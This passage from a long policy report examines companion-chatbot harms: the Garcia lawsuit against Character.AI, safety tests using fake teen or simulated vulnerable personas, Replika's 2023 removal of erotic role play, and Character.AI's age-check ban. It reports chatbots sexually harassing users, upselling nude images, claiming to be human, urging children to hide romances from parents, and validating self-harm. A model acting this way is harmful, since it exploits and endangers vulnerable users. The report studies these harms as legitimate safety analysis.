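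FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objected at once. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged the court to let the defendants appeal immediately, arguing that assembling words into intelligible messages is the essence of speech, whatever technology someone uses. FIRE also called Conway's analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

FIRE has a point, because Barrett's example concerns software that deletes other people's posts, while a companion chatbot writes sentences that mean something to the person reading them. But nobody chose the sentences that Setzer read. The user who wrote the Daenerys persona made a creative choice, as did the engineers who trained the model, in a looser sense, but neither knew what it would answer. If courts end up distinguishing between creating a persona and generating its replies, a law that forbids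 people to write certain personas would face a stronger free-speech objection than a lawsuit over a particular reply. Conway left the question open, and her trial court order does not bind other courts.

Conway's second main ruling may matter more to companies. Under Florida law, makers are strictly liable for defective products, so a plaintiff need not prove carelessness, but courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. Conway allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the app's design, including its lack of an age check, its lack of a way to report problems, and the characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas expressed in the chats.

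This distinction is hard to apply to role play. One alleged design defect is that characters stammer and say things like "Uhm", but these mannerisms reach the user as words. A persona is likewise both a piece of writing and a setting that controls how the software behaves. An age check, by contrast, is clearly part of the design. The ruling therefore gave companies a stronger legal reason to control who may talk to a character than to change what the character says.

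Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and two theories of Google's liability. On negligence, she reasoned that if Garcia's account was true, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

Other families also sued, including two that filed *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* in a federal court in Texas in December 2024. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) lists reported cases on Character.AI, including a 17-year-old whose companion allegedly suggested that he kill his parents for limiting his screen time, and an 11-year-old who had allegedly been exposed to sexual content on the site since she was about nine.

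None of these claims reached a verdict. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, including suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) found no settlement terms in the documents. The parties had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to the filing quoted in AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026), but judges still had to approve it. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid a public trial over a child's death, so the agreement is poor evidence of whether the claims were valid.

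### How a fictional frame leads to harm

The allegations are unproven, but such replies are unsurprising given how these systems work. To help somebody in danger, the chatbot has to stop the story, say that it is software, ask plainly what is wrong and refer the user to a person, but its instructions and training favour staying in role.

The chatbot also has to recognise the danger, which is harder in fiction. In a story about separated lovers, a promise to come home is an ordinary line, and the other lover would most likely say yes. A parent who knew how Setzer had been doing might have taken it as a warning, but a filter for words about suicide would have found none. Setzer was also writing as Daenero, so even an open statement of despair could have belonged to the character. Human readers have the same difficulty, which is why Nguyen and colleagues left pure storytelling out of their study.

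Scenes tend to escalate gradually because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far. If the last ten messages were tender, a slightly more intimate one fits, and the next reply then has to match that. Cruelty or despair can build in the same way. A check that examines one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any single step, even though the scene has reached a point that the company would never have allowed as an opening.

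Some personas are harmful as written. A character described as a jealous boyfriend will, as described, demand the user's time and resent her friends. Lee and Joseph found that authors on Character.AI often cast the user as the weaker party, which gives a domineering character someone to control. A reviewer could catch such a persona by reading its description. But if Garcia's lawyers are right about the character that ignored its instructions, a character can cause harm even when its description is harmless. In Setzer's case, too, the alleged harm came from a character who professed love.

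### Researchers posing as vulnerable users

Three groups have tested whether companion chatbots produce such scenes. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, the campaign group ParentsTogether Action and its partner, Heat Initiative, invented five children aged 12 to 15. Adult researchers opened a Character.AI account for each child and chose ten characters to suit that child's interests, each with at least 5,000 previous user interactions. The researchers talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age in the first five minutes. They then talked for another 30 to 60 minutes with each of the 26 characters that offered ideas of their own and showed curiosity about the child.

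In about 50 hours of conversation with the 50 characters, the researchers counted 669 harmful replies. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or harm to oneself or others, 58 as risks to mental health and 44 as racism or hate speech. Some characters told the child to keep a romance secret from her parents. Others insisted that they were human or claimed to feel abandoned when the child was away.

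The group published its transcripts, so readers can check its judgements. The reported rate of one harmful interaction every five minutes is hard to interpret without the total number of replies. If the characters replied once a minute, roughly 22% of replies were harmful, and if they replied three times a minute, about 7% were. The researchers raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations. They also spent most of their time with the liveliest characters, which raised the count, although a real child may well prefer lively characters too.

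Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, assessed Character.AI together with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, which works on mental health. The testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults, and looked for harms that earlier research had documented, such as sexual misconduct, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. Character.AI refused many of the requests from teenage accounts, but the testers still got sexual and dangerous replies. They rated the risk "unacceptable" and recommended that nobody under 18 use the site.

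Their most useful finding was that the limits for teenagers seemed to vanish when some testers used the voice feature instead of typing. This suggests that at least some of the protection came from filters on the text chat, and that the characters themselves had not become more cautious. A company that relies on such filters has to rebuild them for every new feature.

Both groups tested Character.AI after it introduced protections for teenagers in late 2024. The company has since ended open-ended chat for under-18s, so their results apply to a service it no longer offers to minors.

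The third test, reported in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), used a language model instead of human testers. The model played nine adults in conversations with Replika. Eight were one man and one woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder). The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist reviewed the character descriptions, and a second program checked every line for consistency before it went to Replika.

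Each simulated user first made small talk with Replika, which was set to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. The user then went through nine of the study's 25 scenarios, four specific to the user's condition and five that every user shared. Another language model labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. That average apparently includes the small talk, since nine scenarios of at most 15 turns each cannot account for all the replies. The rate within the scenarios was therefore probably higher, and it varied widely.

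| What the simulated user brought up | Harmful replies from Replika |
|---|---|
| Disordered eating (four scenarios) | 43.8% to 62.5% |
| Drink or drugs as a way to cope with trauma | 56.2% |
| Risky sexual role play | 48.6% |
| Withdrawal from other people | 46.9% |
| Violent fantasies | 31.2% |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0.0% |

Replika did best when the danger was most explicit, and badly when the user presented something harmful as discipline, a private comfort or part of a scene. This fits the explanation that fiction and indirect language hide distress. However, most of these figures come from only two conversations each, and Replika may have had special safeguards for talk of suicide.

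Juneja and Lomidze classed 90.9% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring, and most of the harm came from these rather than from cruel ones. When a simulated user said they intended to do something dangerous, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. Replika told a user who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Daniel, the devoted partner described earlier, might have said the same, and a ban on cruel or violent personas would not have prevented that reply.

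On Character.AI, the same nine users received harmful replies 35.7% of the time, more than twice the rate on Replika. Supportive replies to risky statements were again the main source. But Juneja and Lomidze did not run the scenarios on an assistant without a persona, so their results cannot separate the harm caused by role play from the harm caused by chatbots' general tendency to agree.

The labels are also less certain than they look. The model's judgements of harm matched human ones in 86.8% of a sample of 250 exchanges. But if about 15% of replies are harmful, a program that labelled every reply harmless would be right about 85% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the model picks out harmful replies.

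### How often ordinary users meet such scenes

None of these three tests can show how often harmful scenes occur in ordinary use, because all three were designed to provoke them, as safety tests should be. Juneja and Lomidze wrote their scenarios because risky topics may not arise on their own. Their second program kept each simulated user on the subject for up to 15 turns, while a real person might laugh, change the subject or close the app.

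The tests could also underestimate the danger. The longest conversations in the ParentsTogether study lasted about an hour, while Setzer used the site for ten months. A tester who feels nothing for the character can't show what a possessive or despairing reply does to someone who loves it. The tests also can't record the conversations in which a character helped, so nobody can use the results to weigh harm against benefit.

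The donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied are closer to ordinary use, and about one in ten contained some harm. But the donors were adult volunteers, and the study's definition of harm included content much milder than encouragement to self-injury. People whose chats went badly may also be less willing to share them, or more willing if they want to warn others.

The companies could produce a better estimate because they hold the conversations. An independent team could draw a random sample of users, with identifying details removed, and count how many encountered a dangerous scene and whether the user or the chatbot started it. The sample would have to be very large. Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users, according to Juneja and Lomidze. If only one in 100,000 encountered such a scene in a given month, that would still be 200 people, and a sample of 1,000 users would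 almost certainly include none of them.

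## Replika's removal of erotic role play in 2023

In February 2023, Replika became the first major companion app to remove a whole kind of role play. Until then, paying users could flirt and act out sexual scenes with their companions. Users called this erotic role play, or ERP. Luka, the American company that runs Replika, switched it off worldwide just after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop handling Italian users' data.

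### The Italian order and the complaints

The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), dealt with personal data and the safety of children. Officials had seen press reports of tests in which Replika gave children highly unsuitable replies. They checked the sign-up process and found that it asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. Replika did not block users who said they were underage. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's terms allowed children to use it from age 13 with a parent's permission. The authority also objected that the privacy policy did not explain how Luka used children's data. It ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of everyone in Italy and to report within 20 days on what it had done.

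The order did not require Luka to remove erotic role play, in Italy or anywhere else. Luka blocked the app in Italy, which would have been enough to comply for the time being, but it also removed the feature in the rest of the world. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the order. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a consumer guide to the app, attributes it to complaints that the companions were too sexually forward. Both may be right, since the Italian officials cited such complaints. Luka publicly explained the removal by saying it had never intended the app for explicit content, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. This explanation is hard to believe because Luka sold sexual role play by subscription.

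Users had been complaining for years about unwanted sexual behaviour from Replika. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025), a Drexel University study, drew on 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews of Replika posted between September 2017 and October 2023. The researchers dropped the shortest and longest reviews and kept the 35,105 that were negative in tone. A language model then picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of unwanted sexual behaviour. Human readers rejected 240 of these and sorted the remaining 800 by what had happened. A review could go into more than one category.

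| What the reviewer complained of | Share of the 800 reviews |
|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued after the user objected | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's own | 13.2% |
| Advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription | 11.6% |
| Failure of safety features, such as downvotes or relationship settings | 10.6% |
| Sexual talk very early in the acquaintance | 9.9% |
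| Disturbing role-play scenes | 2.9% |
| Harassment without further detail | 39.6% |

Several reviewers received a blurred picture, recognisably of a nude or underwear, and then a prompt to subscribe to see it. One got this offer on the seventh message, and the reason the companion gave was that it had "missed" them. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors, including one in elementary school.

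The 800 reviews are only about half of one percent of those collected, and such complaints made up 2.97% of reviews in the worst month, December 2022. The true number is probably higher, because nobody checked the full set of negative reviews for complaints the model had missed, and the longest and perhaps most detailed reviews were left out. The company's own product decisions probably caused many of the advances, judging by the timing of the complaints. Replika's avatars began sending selfies around September 2022, with erotic ones at first limited to female avatars, and complaints peaked in December, when male avatars began sending erotic selfies too.

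The share of reviews complaining of harassment fell sharply after the removal, which is the best evidence that the restriction did what its supporters wanted. But a wave of angry reviews about the removal would also have lowered that share, even if the number of people complaining of harassment had not changed.

### How the change looked to users

After the removal, Replika companions that had answered sexual messages in kind replied, "let's change the subject". The Jakarta Post's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose. They had begun as friends, become lovers and eventually declared themselves married in the app. In early February, Lily Rose started rebuffing him.

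Luka gave users no warning, and at first they did not know why the change had happened or whether it would last. Some had paid $299.99 for a lifetime subscription. About half of all Replika users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier case study that De Freitas and colleagues cite. On Reddit, where many users gathered, moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. PC Gamer quotes one user who mourned "a loving companion who was happy and excited to see me". Users of the free version, who had never had access to erotic role play, also reported that their companions' personalities had changed.

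The companions kept their names and histories after the change, but they refused erotic role play in their own voices. A message from Luka saying it had switched off a feature would have annoyed users like Butterworth, but when his Replika wife of three years changed the subject instead, she seemed to have stopped wanting him.

Luka partly reversed the change seven weeks later. On 24 March its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that users who had signed up before 1 February could choose to go back to the old version of their companion, with erotic role play restored (Tong, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Reuters). Kuyda said the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". New users did not get the option.

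### The fine and Replika's rules since

In June 2023, the Italian authority agreed to suspend its order if Luka met conditions, which Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) lists. Luka had to ask for a date of birth at registration, stop rejected minors from entering a different one, and submit a plan for keeping out under-18s. Luka also proposed two versions for Italy, a free one and a paid one with "romantic but not sexual" content. Users of the paid version would have to enter a payment card as a second check on their age.

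The same decision, made in April 2025, led to a €5 million fine, which the authority announced that May. According to EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority could have fined an app with no sexual content on the same grounds. Luka is contesting the decision in court, and the authority has opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

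Replika's rules for adults have become less clear. Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026) reports that the company now says it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings about emotional dependence. But in Facebook's ad library, Namvarpour and colleagues found that Replika was promoting its companions with flirting, role play and provocative selfies in the summer of 2024. Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users also still got harmful replies when they brought up risky sexual role play, so whatever limit now applies does not keep the subject out of the app.

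### Mourning for a companion that still answers

The Replika update let researchers study a sudden change that users had not chosen, which surveys of companion users lack. De Freitas and colleagues downloaded 12,793 posts from Reddit communities with "replika" in their names, written by 3,784 people in January and February 2023. Of the posts, 3,072 came before 3 February and 9,721 after. One language model classified each post as positive, negative or neutral, and another assigned it an emotion such as anger, sadness or joy.

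Before the update, there were 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards, there were 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day. Negative posts rose from about 25% to 38% of all posts. There was no such rise at the same time of year in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains it. Many of the positive posts were jokes, ironic remarks or tips for getting round the filter.

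To check whether the posts that the model had labelled sad expressed grief rather than ordinary annoyance, two authors read 100 of them. The writers explicitly expressed sadness in 65 posts, linked it to changes in their Replika in 60, and described losing the companion altogether in 40.

The researchers measured mental health by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone" and "I want to die". Posts containing them rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The rate rose fivefold but was still below one post in 150, and such phrases are not enough to diagnose anyone. Mentions of refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. The study also compared posts rather than following the same people over time. Users who were content in January had little reason to post, and the update may have prompted users who were already unwell to start posting. The data end in February, before Luka restored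 the feature, so they cannot show how long the distress lasted.

Two surveys help to explain why the reaction was so strong. In one, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated their companion above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, and below only a close family member. They also felt no closer to colleagues than to apps and brands, which suggests they were unusually solitary. In the other, 120 users imagined that various things they were fond of had ceased to exist. Their scores on a combined measure of grief and lost meaning in life averaged 47 out of 100 for a favourite brand, 64 for their Replika and 75 for a pet. They expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing a favourite app or car, so their grief seems to involve more than frustration at losing a good product.

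De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity. People judge whether somebody is still the same person mainly by traits such as character and moral outlook, and less by appearance or memory. Relatives of patients with dementia, for example, sometimes feel that the person they knew is gone. A companion that keeps its name and face but stops expressing desire for the user could create a similar impression. On this account, users were mourning the earlier version of a companion such as Lily Rose, even though they could still chat with the changed one.

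They tested the idea by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also learned they could return to the old version.

| Imagined update | Mourning without a way back (0 to 100) | Mourning with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
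| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Statistically, the belief that it was no longer the same companion accounted for most of the cold update's effect on mourning. The option to revert reduced mourning but fell far short of eliminating it. When the companion hadn't changed, offering that option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

In another experiment, with 302 users, participants mourned somewhat more when they imagined a companion with better language skills than when they imagined no change (21 versus 14). Mourning rose to 40 when the improved companion could also love more than 600 other users at once, although participants agreed that it was technically more capable.

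Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence of cause than the Reddit posts, but they measured what people expected to feel about an imaginary event. Participants also answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page. Feeling bereft may have led them to agree that the companion was a different person, whereas De Freitas and colleagues propose that the perceived change in identity causes the mourning. Their broader claim, that a company can cause grief by altering a companion, is better supported, and *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites similar evidence from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.

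### Whether an opt-in would have served both groups

The February update protected people who had never wanted sexual role play and hurt people who had built a relationship around it. The two groups overlapped a little, since some reviewers who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting also complained that the companion was too sexual. Most of the conflict arose because Replika applied the same rule to all users.

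Replika already had something like an opt-in. Users could set the companion to be a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and full erotic role play required a subscription. The settings failed because the model's replies did not follow them. One reviewer had chosen "brother" to avoid advances but still received them.

The filter Luka introduced in February was more reliable, and from March the company applied it to some accounts and not others. Luka could therefore have let each user choose from the beginning, with sexual content off unless an adult asked for it. The user who wanted a brother would have had one, and Butterworth would have kept Lily Rose. Luka's eventual rule gave existing users a choice but shut out new adults based on when they joined, which has nothing to do with what they want.

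The company would also have had to stop advertising the setting through the companion. If a character can send a blurred picture to users who have declined sexual content, they have to keep refusing, and the company earns money whenever a user gives in. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that consent be specific and easy to withdraw, with a safeword that always works and limits that the chatbot remembers. Users who had opted in would need these protections too, because they may want some kinds of sexual role play and not others.

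A filter also has drawbacks for users who never opt in to erotic role play. One reviewer on the free version could not discuss a personal problem because it was "somewhat sexual". Luka would have had to block the companion's advances while still letting users talk about a sexual assault or a medical worry. That requires more than a list of forbidden words.

An opt-in would have done much less to address the Italian authority's concerns, since a 13-year-old can agree to sexual content as easily as an adult can. It would have needed a reliable age check, which Replika did not have until February 2023. It also would not have made adults less dependent on companions they had chosen as lovers. Those users would still have been exposed to later updates, including any that left the sexual content alone but made the companion colder.

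## Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI left its characters as they were but stopped anyone under 18 from talking to them freely, whereas Luka changed how every Replika companion behaved. Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025. According to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), minors could at first chat for up to two hours a day. The company would lower that limit over the following weeks and end open-ended chat for them by 25 November.

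Teenagers already had a restricted version of the site before the ban. Bloomberg's Metz reported that they used a separate model, with fewer characters and narrower conversations. The company had also limited romantic chat, notified users of the time they had spent and given parents a tool for following their children's use. According to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, Character.AI's chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, said these measures had already lost the company much of its under-18 audience, and he expected the ban to drive away more. Any count of teenagers who left after November will therefore exclude those put off by the earlier limits.

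### The company's reasons

In the announcement, which Movieguide quotes at length, Character.AI mentioned news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats, and called the ban "the right thing to do given the questions that have been raised". At the time, Garcia and other parents were suing the company, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating it along with six other companies. The day before the announcement, senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

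Anand denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision, according to CCStartup. He told Bloomberg that the industry did not yet understand what long-term, open-ended chats do to people: "We don't know whether they're good or bad." In the same interview he said that users come to the site for a creative outlet and "want to be able to role play". The company would offer minors other ways to role play.

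Anand was therefore taking away what he believed young users came for, without claiming that it harmed them. That is a reasonable precaution when the worst possible outcome is a child's death. The company's lawyers would probably have advised the same ban, since Judge Conway had ruled five months earlier that Garcia could sue over the lack of an age check.

### How Stories differs from chat

Character.AI launched a replacement called Stories on the day it cut off chat. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to choose-your-own-adventure apps. The player picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or lets the software generate one. The result is an illustrated story that branches at each decision the player makes. Players can go back and choose differently.

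Suppose a 15-year-old used to confide in a character like Daniel, the devoted partner described earlier. In Stories, she can put him in a mystery with a detective and type the premise that the two are stuck in a theatre overnight. She might then choose whether Daniel searches the cellar or waits by the door, but she can't tell him that she failed an exam.

Stories removes most of the responsiveness that Namvarpour and colleagues connect with attachment, because Daniel now reacts to an option that any player could have picked. It also weakens the user's shared past with him, because a replay restarts the plot and, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* (2025), the company says Stories will not reuse sensitive content from old chats. Daniel's apparent feelings mostly remain. He keeps his name and manner, and a romance plot could still have him declare his love.

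Unlike open-ended chat, Stories can also come to an end. Its weak point is that the player can write the premise freely. If the filters allow it, the girl could type that Daniel comforts her after a terrible day and then read a whole scene of it, though she could not answer him in her own words. Nobody seems to have tested whether Stories makes teenagers less attached. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, talking about emotional matters increased people's reliance on a chatbot more than the chatbot's warm manner did. That is some reason to think that losing the place to confide matters more than keeping the character.

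Minors kept the site's feed and its tools for making videos and streams, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. They could also create characters and reread their old chats. TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reports that Anand admitted users spend a "much smaller percentage" of their time on such features than on chat.

### What young people did with the characters

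Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied some of the site's keenest users before the ban. They observed Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group chat platform, from July 2024 to March 2025 and analysed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves. About two thirds gave their age, and about three quarters of those were minors. Among the 2,110 members under 18, 59% had made at least one character.

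The researchers then sorted 148 other posts by minors and identified three purposes. "Restoration" is recovering from upset, for instance by venting to a comforting character. "Exploration" is inventing things, such as new plots for existing heroes. "Transformation" is trying to work out who one is, sometimes by acting out a version of one's own life. The same teenager might do all three in a week. One 14-year-old made characters for role play, went to them at other times to vent, and "sometimes I created chaos with them".

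Many of these "characters" were groups, such as a troupe of travelling actors or the people at a summer camp. Teenagers role-played with the whole group in a single chat, typing both dialogue and stage directions. Some felt this had improved their writing. Others took ideas from their chats to Wattpad, where people publish their own fiction.

Fans of existing books, shows and performers described similar uses to one another on Reddit. Lopez and Taylor (2026), in *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?*, analysed 813 comments, nearly all from 2025, and grouped the motives under five headings:

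- taking part in a fandom;
- having a place free of judgement;
- making up for missing company;
- contact with people in real life;
- entertainment.

Lopez and Taylor point out that fans used the characters both to meet social needs and to avoid other people.

Neither study shows how common these uses are. People who join a company's Discord community are enthusiasts, and nobody checked the ages they gave. Lopez and Taylor had two assistants, both fans, look for comments in which people explained why they used the characters. They did not select by age, so many of the comments may come from adults.

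Stories preserves exploration best, but only partly. A teenager can still put two favourite heroes into a new plot, and those who used chats to act out scenes may like having a small cast. But teenagers now choose what happens instead of writing the lines, and if chatting improved anyone's writing, it was presumably because they wrote half of the chat. Those who enjoy making characters can still make them, but can no longer talk to them to find out how they turned out.

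The ban removes most of the restoration that chat offered, because a story can distract someone from a bad day but can't listen to them. This is the biggest loss for a teenager with nobody else to tell, and also the loss that the ban's supporters most wanted, because dependence is most likely to begin with comfort. The ban also limits transformation. The user who tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, in the accounts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, needed it to respond to a question specific to them. A branching story could do that only if one of its options happened to fit. Stories still serve the fans' interest in entertainment and fandom fairly well, but not their wish for company.

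### How the age check works and how it errs

The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI used to rely on the age users gave, and 22 of the people in the Discord study openly said they were under 13, the site's minimum age. For the ban, it built a model that estimates age from data it already has. The model uses the types of characters someone chats with, as Welle reports in *Character.AI Implements Age Restrictions, Banning Users Under 18 from AI Character Chats*, along with login details, activity on the site and data from other companies.

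Users the model classifies as adults do not have to do anything, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). A user it flags as a minor can appeal by taking a selfie. If the selfie check fails, the user can send an identity document to Persona, an outside identity-verification firm. PiunikaWeb adds that Persona keeps the document for a week and that Character.AI never sees it.

Behaviour is weak evidence of age. The model may classify a 30-year-old who loves school dramas as a teenager, and the way people type changes little when they turn 18. In the first weeks, the model wrongly flagged some adults, who found no way to prove their age with a document. The company began using Google logins as another signal to reduce such mistakes. The age check was running only in the United States when the ban took effect, so elsewhere the ban presumably still relied largely on the age users had entered.

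OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT estimates age in much the same way, from the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use it and the age of their account. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can keep using ChatGPT with the protections for teenagers until an appeal succeeds, whereas the same mistake on Character.AI now removes an adult's access to open-ended chat.

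A hypothetical example shows how large the two kinds of error can be. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and its model detects 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults.

| Users | Flagged as minors | Passed as adults |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

The model lets 10,000 minors through and blocks 45,000 adults. Although it wrongly flags only 5% of adults, one in three flagged users is an adult because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If 80% of the blocked adults appeal successfully, 9,000 remain blocked. Some minors will presumably appeal too, using an older sibling's face. If 5% of the flagged minors succeed, another 4,500 regain access.

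The company can make the model stricter, but it would then block more adults by mistake. If the model detected 95% of minors and wrongly flagged 10% of adults, it would still miss 5,000 minors and would block 90,000 adults. For each additional minor caught, nine more adults would lose access until they appealed.

The assumed 10% is close to the published figures. Anand said that fewer than 10% of users reported being under 18, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. A year later, state attorneys general counted 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American accounts, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The first figure excludes teenagers who lie about their age, and the second may too. If the true share were 30%, the same model would miss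 30,000 minors and block 35,000 adults.

The 90% is much more of a guess. The model only has to detect teenagers who lied about their age, and Character.AI does not appear to have published any error rates for this. Garcia made a similar complaint when the company announced the ban, calling its age check "meaningless without transparency", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

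### Whether the ban was too broad

Many critics of the ban object that it takes something harmless or useful from most teenagers to protect a few. Ambrose (2026) makes the general case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. She argues that lawmakers are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media, where they were ineffective, and should instead prefer parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The evidence on dependence gives her some support. In chats that adults donated to Nguyen and colleagues, a handful of people produced most of the worrying messages.

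Character.AI had already tried narrower safeguards, and they did not work well enough. Common Sense Media's testers still got dangerous replies on teenage accounts, and filters have trouble recognising danger in fiction. A company that cannot tell which of its teenage users are in danger has a fair case for closing open-ended chat to all of them.

This justifies Character.AI's ban better than it would justify a law for every chatbot. The company's two-hour limit ran for less than four weeks, always as a step towards the ban, so nobody learned whether a lasting limit would have been enough. A poll that members of the Discord community organised in March 2025 also suggests parental supervision as a middle way. Asked for the youngest age at which someone should use the site unsupervised, 56.9% of about 4,000 respondents chose 17, the highest of the ages reported. They were evidently worried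 about younger teenagers, but they were asked about unsupervised use, not use with a parent's supervision.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that it did not change the design features that make people dependent, including adults. She also said that the company had not addressed the psychological effects of suddenly cutting off users who depended on its characters. Replika users' earlier experience made this second concern reasonable, although Character.AI gave nearly four weeks' notice, while Luka, Replika's maker, had given none.

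### The ban in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of how easily minors get past the age check. Adults could run one using ParentsTogether's method, by opening accounts, behaving as 14-year-olds do and counting how many the model flags. The attorneys general's figure of 2.1 million accounts doesn't measure evasion, because minors can still hold accounts and use Stories. There also seems to be no public count of how many teenagers started using Stories and how many left.

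The company kept the rule when it launched a series of very short AI-made dramas in July 2026. Only viewers over 18 could talk to the characters and role-play other plots with them, according to FeedBagel's *Character.ai launches AI-produced microdramas with interactive chat features for users 18+*.

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Its finances suggest that the ban did not ruin it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million, so it was losing a lot of money while teenagers could still chat. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy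 Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without its legal costs. Losing teenagers may have reduced its advertising income, but no figure for that is public.

On 2 December the company named a winning bidder for the site, with a bid of just over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. If the court approves the sale, adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. Teenagers who stayed after the ban would lose the characters they had made and the old chats they can still read.

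If the company uses the same age check to divide the accounts, an adult whom the model wrongly flagged as a minor and who never appealed could lose everything, while the private chats of a minor who passed as an adult would go to the new owner. The state attorneys general want the court to exclude sensitive data from the sale, along with the models that the company trained on it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, explains that they include the models because Character.AI trains on users' conversations, and deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Teenagers' chats may therefore still shape the replies that adults get from characters those teenagers can no longer use.

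## Limits on romantic and sexual role play at OpenAI and Meta

Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chat. OpenAI, and at first Meta, kept their chatbots open to teenagers but prohibited certain kinds of scene. For example, ChatGPT may still play a job interviewer or a talking dragon for a 15-year-old, but not a boyfriend. This narrower rule preserves much of what Character.AI's ban removed, but it works only if the model detects prohibited scenes and follows the rule however long the conversation lasts.

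### OpenAI's rules for adults and teenagers

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behaviour the company trains its models towards. The October 2025 edition bars erotica for users of all ages, except in scientific, historical, artistic and similar contexts where it is appropriate. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, ChatGPT should describe the tension between them and leave out the explicit part.

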